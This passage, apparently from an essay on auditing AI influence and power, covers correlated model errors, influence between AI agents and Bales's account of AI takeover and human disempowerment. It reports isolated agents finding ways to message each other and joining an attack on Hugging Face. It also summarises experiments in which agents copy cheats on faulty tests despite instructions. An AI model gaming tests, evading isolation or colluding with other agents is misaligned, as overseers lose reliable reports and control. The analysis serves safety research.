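Models can also vote the same way when nobody directs them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, particularly if they share a developer or a basic design. More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could have affected these correlations.

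*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on how much one expected. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. But if half the questions are easy and neither model ever misses those, each must miss 40 per cent of the hard ones. Both would then be wrong on 8 per cent of all questions, even if their errors on the hard ones were independent. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find twice as many shared errors as expected and might attribute the excess to the models.

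Suppose that, in the town, rival firms developed Alder, Birch and Cedar separately and no one can direct more than one of them, but all three always vote alike. The two residents who cast their own votes can never change the result, just as if one firm cast all three votes. If a resident took her vote back from Alder, it would decide the result a quarter of the time, when those two residents both opposed Birch and Cedar.

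It seems wrong to call this concentrated power, because no actor could use it. It is closer to the case where everyone loses power and nobody gains it. The earlier rule of counting identical copies as one actor makes sense when one edit would change them all, and no such edit exists here. But the agreement is still dangerous, because anyone who discovered what wording all three assistants respond to could win every vote by drafting the proposals. An audit should therefore report how many parties can direct the assistants and, separately, how often the assistants disagree.

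### Influence between machines

AI agents can also influence one another. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page suggests that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

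OpenAI had a great deal of influence over this outcome in one sense, since the attack wouldn't have happened if it hadn't run the agents. This comparison with running no agents helps decide who should have prevented the attack, but it doesn't show who directed the agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from this and similar cases that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group.

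In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured influence between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

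Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. It is tempting to subtract these and report an influence of 0.9. But those records appear to have come from live teammates working on the same problems, and some problems may simply invite cheating more than others. The experiments in which Vaid altered what agents saw are a better guide:

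| Change to what agents see | Model | Share who cheat | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | GPT-4.1 | 9% to 86% | 0.77 |
| One accepted cheat in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% to 96% | 0.52 |
| One accepted cheat in the record | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% to 58% | 0.41 |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% to 44% | 0.38 |
| A warning from an honest agent about a cheat without a label | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% to 15% | −0.61 |

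Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, because Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

People still have a role when machines influence each other. Whoever wrote the sentence about acceptance raised cheating by 38 percentage points, perhaps without expecting to. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The agents may have taken the cheats as permission, or may just have learned from them how to pass.

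Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the second problem, no other agent followed the planted cheater's example. All the experiments used programming tasks with a faulty test, so they can't show whether a bad recommendation would spread between medical assistants in the same way.

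Anyone counting actors should test assistants together as well as separately. Alder, Birch and Cedar could pass every individual test and still copy each other once they share a record. Whoever can add an entry to that record might then influence all three without owning any of them.

### Power that no human holds

If no person or organisation can direct a group of agents, a measure limited to human power has nobody to assign their influence to. Suppose such a system casts some of the town's five votes, always as a bloc:

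| Votes the system casts | Effective number of humans | Human share of voting power | Can the remaining voters win together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | Undefined | 0% | No |

The effective number of humans falls at first, but only because some residents have given up their votes. When the system casts three votes, no resident has any power, so each resident's share is zero divided by zero and the effective number is undefined. The measure therefore fails just when people lose control of the vote. Adding the system to the list of actors solves this, and so does asking what the remaining voters could achieve if they all agreed.

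An AI system can gain power without people losing any. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that arguments about AI takeover often fail to distinguish "power to" from "power over". An AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to gain the ability to do things, but it can gain that ability without taking anything from anyone. Similarly, a researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer leaves other people better able to live their lives.

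Bales separates three kinds of human disempowerment, and they need different measures. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Bales concentrates on cases where they use this power, but a measure of freedom from influence would also detect power they hold but don't use. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Measures of individual control should detect this whatever the cause. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could keep full control of their homes, jobs and friendships while this happened, so detecting it requires measuring what they can do together about shared outcomes.

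Whether AI systems with great power would disempower people depends on the systems' goals and how strong they are. Bales thinks the risk is greatest if more resources would always help them achieve their goals. They would have reason to control people's labour only if they were strong enough to do so but not so strong that human labour was useless to them. Trade might also take fewer resources than force. Limited goals would make both incapacitation and disenfranchisement less likely. Bales considers the existing arguments for the most extreme assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

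How much influence people have lost can depend on which outcomes are counted, as one of Bales's cases shows. Suppose people keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People have lost little influence over life on Earth, but their share of all the influence in the galaxy is close to zero. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, but accepts that some would deny it is disempowerment, because people could still build a flourishing society of their own.
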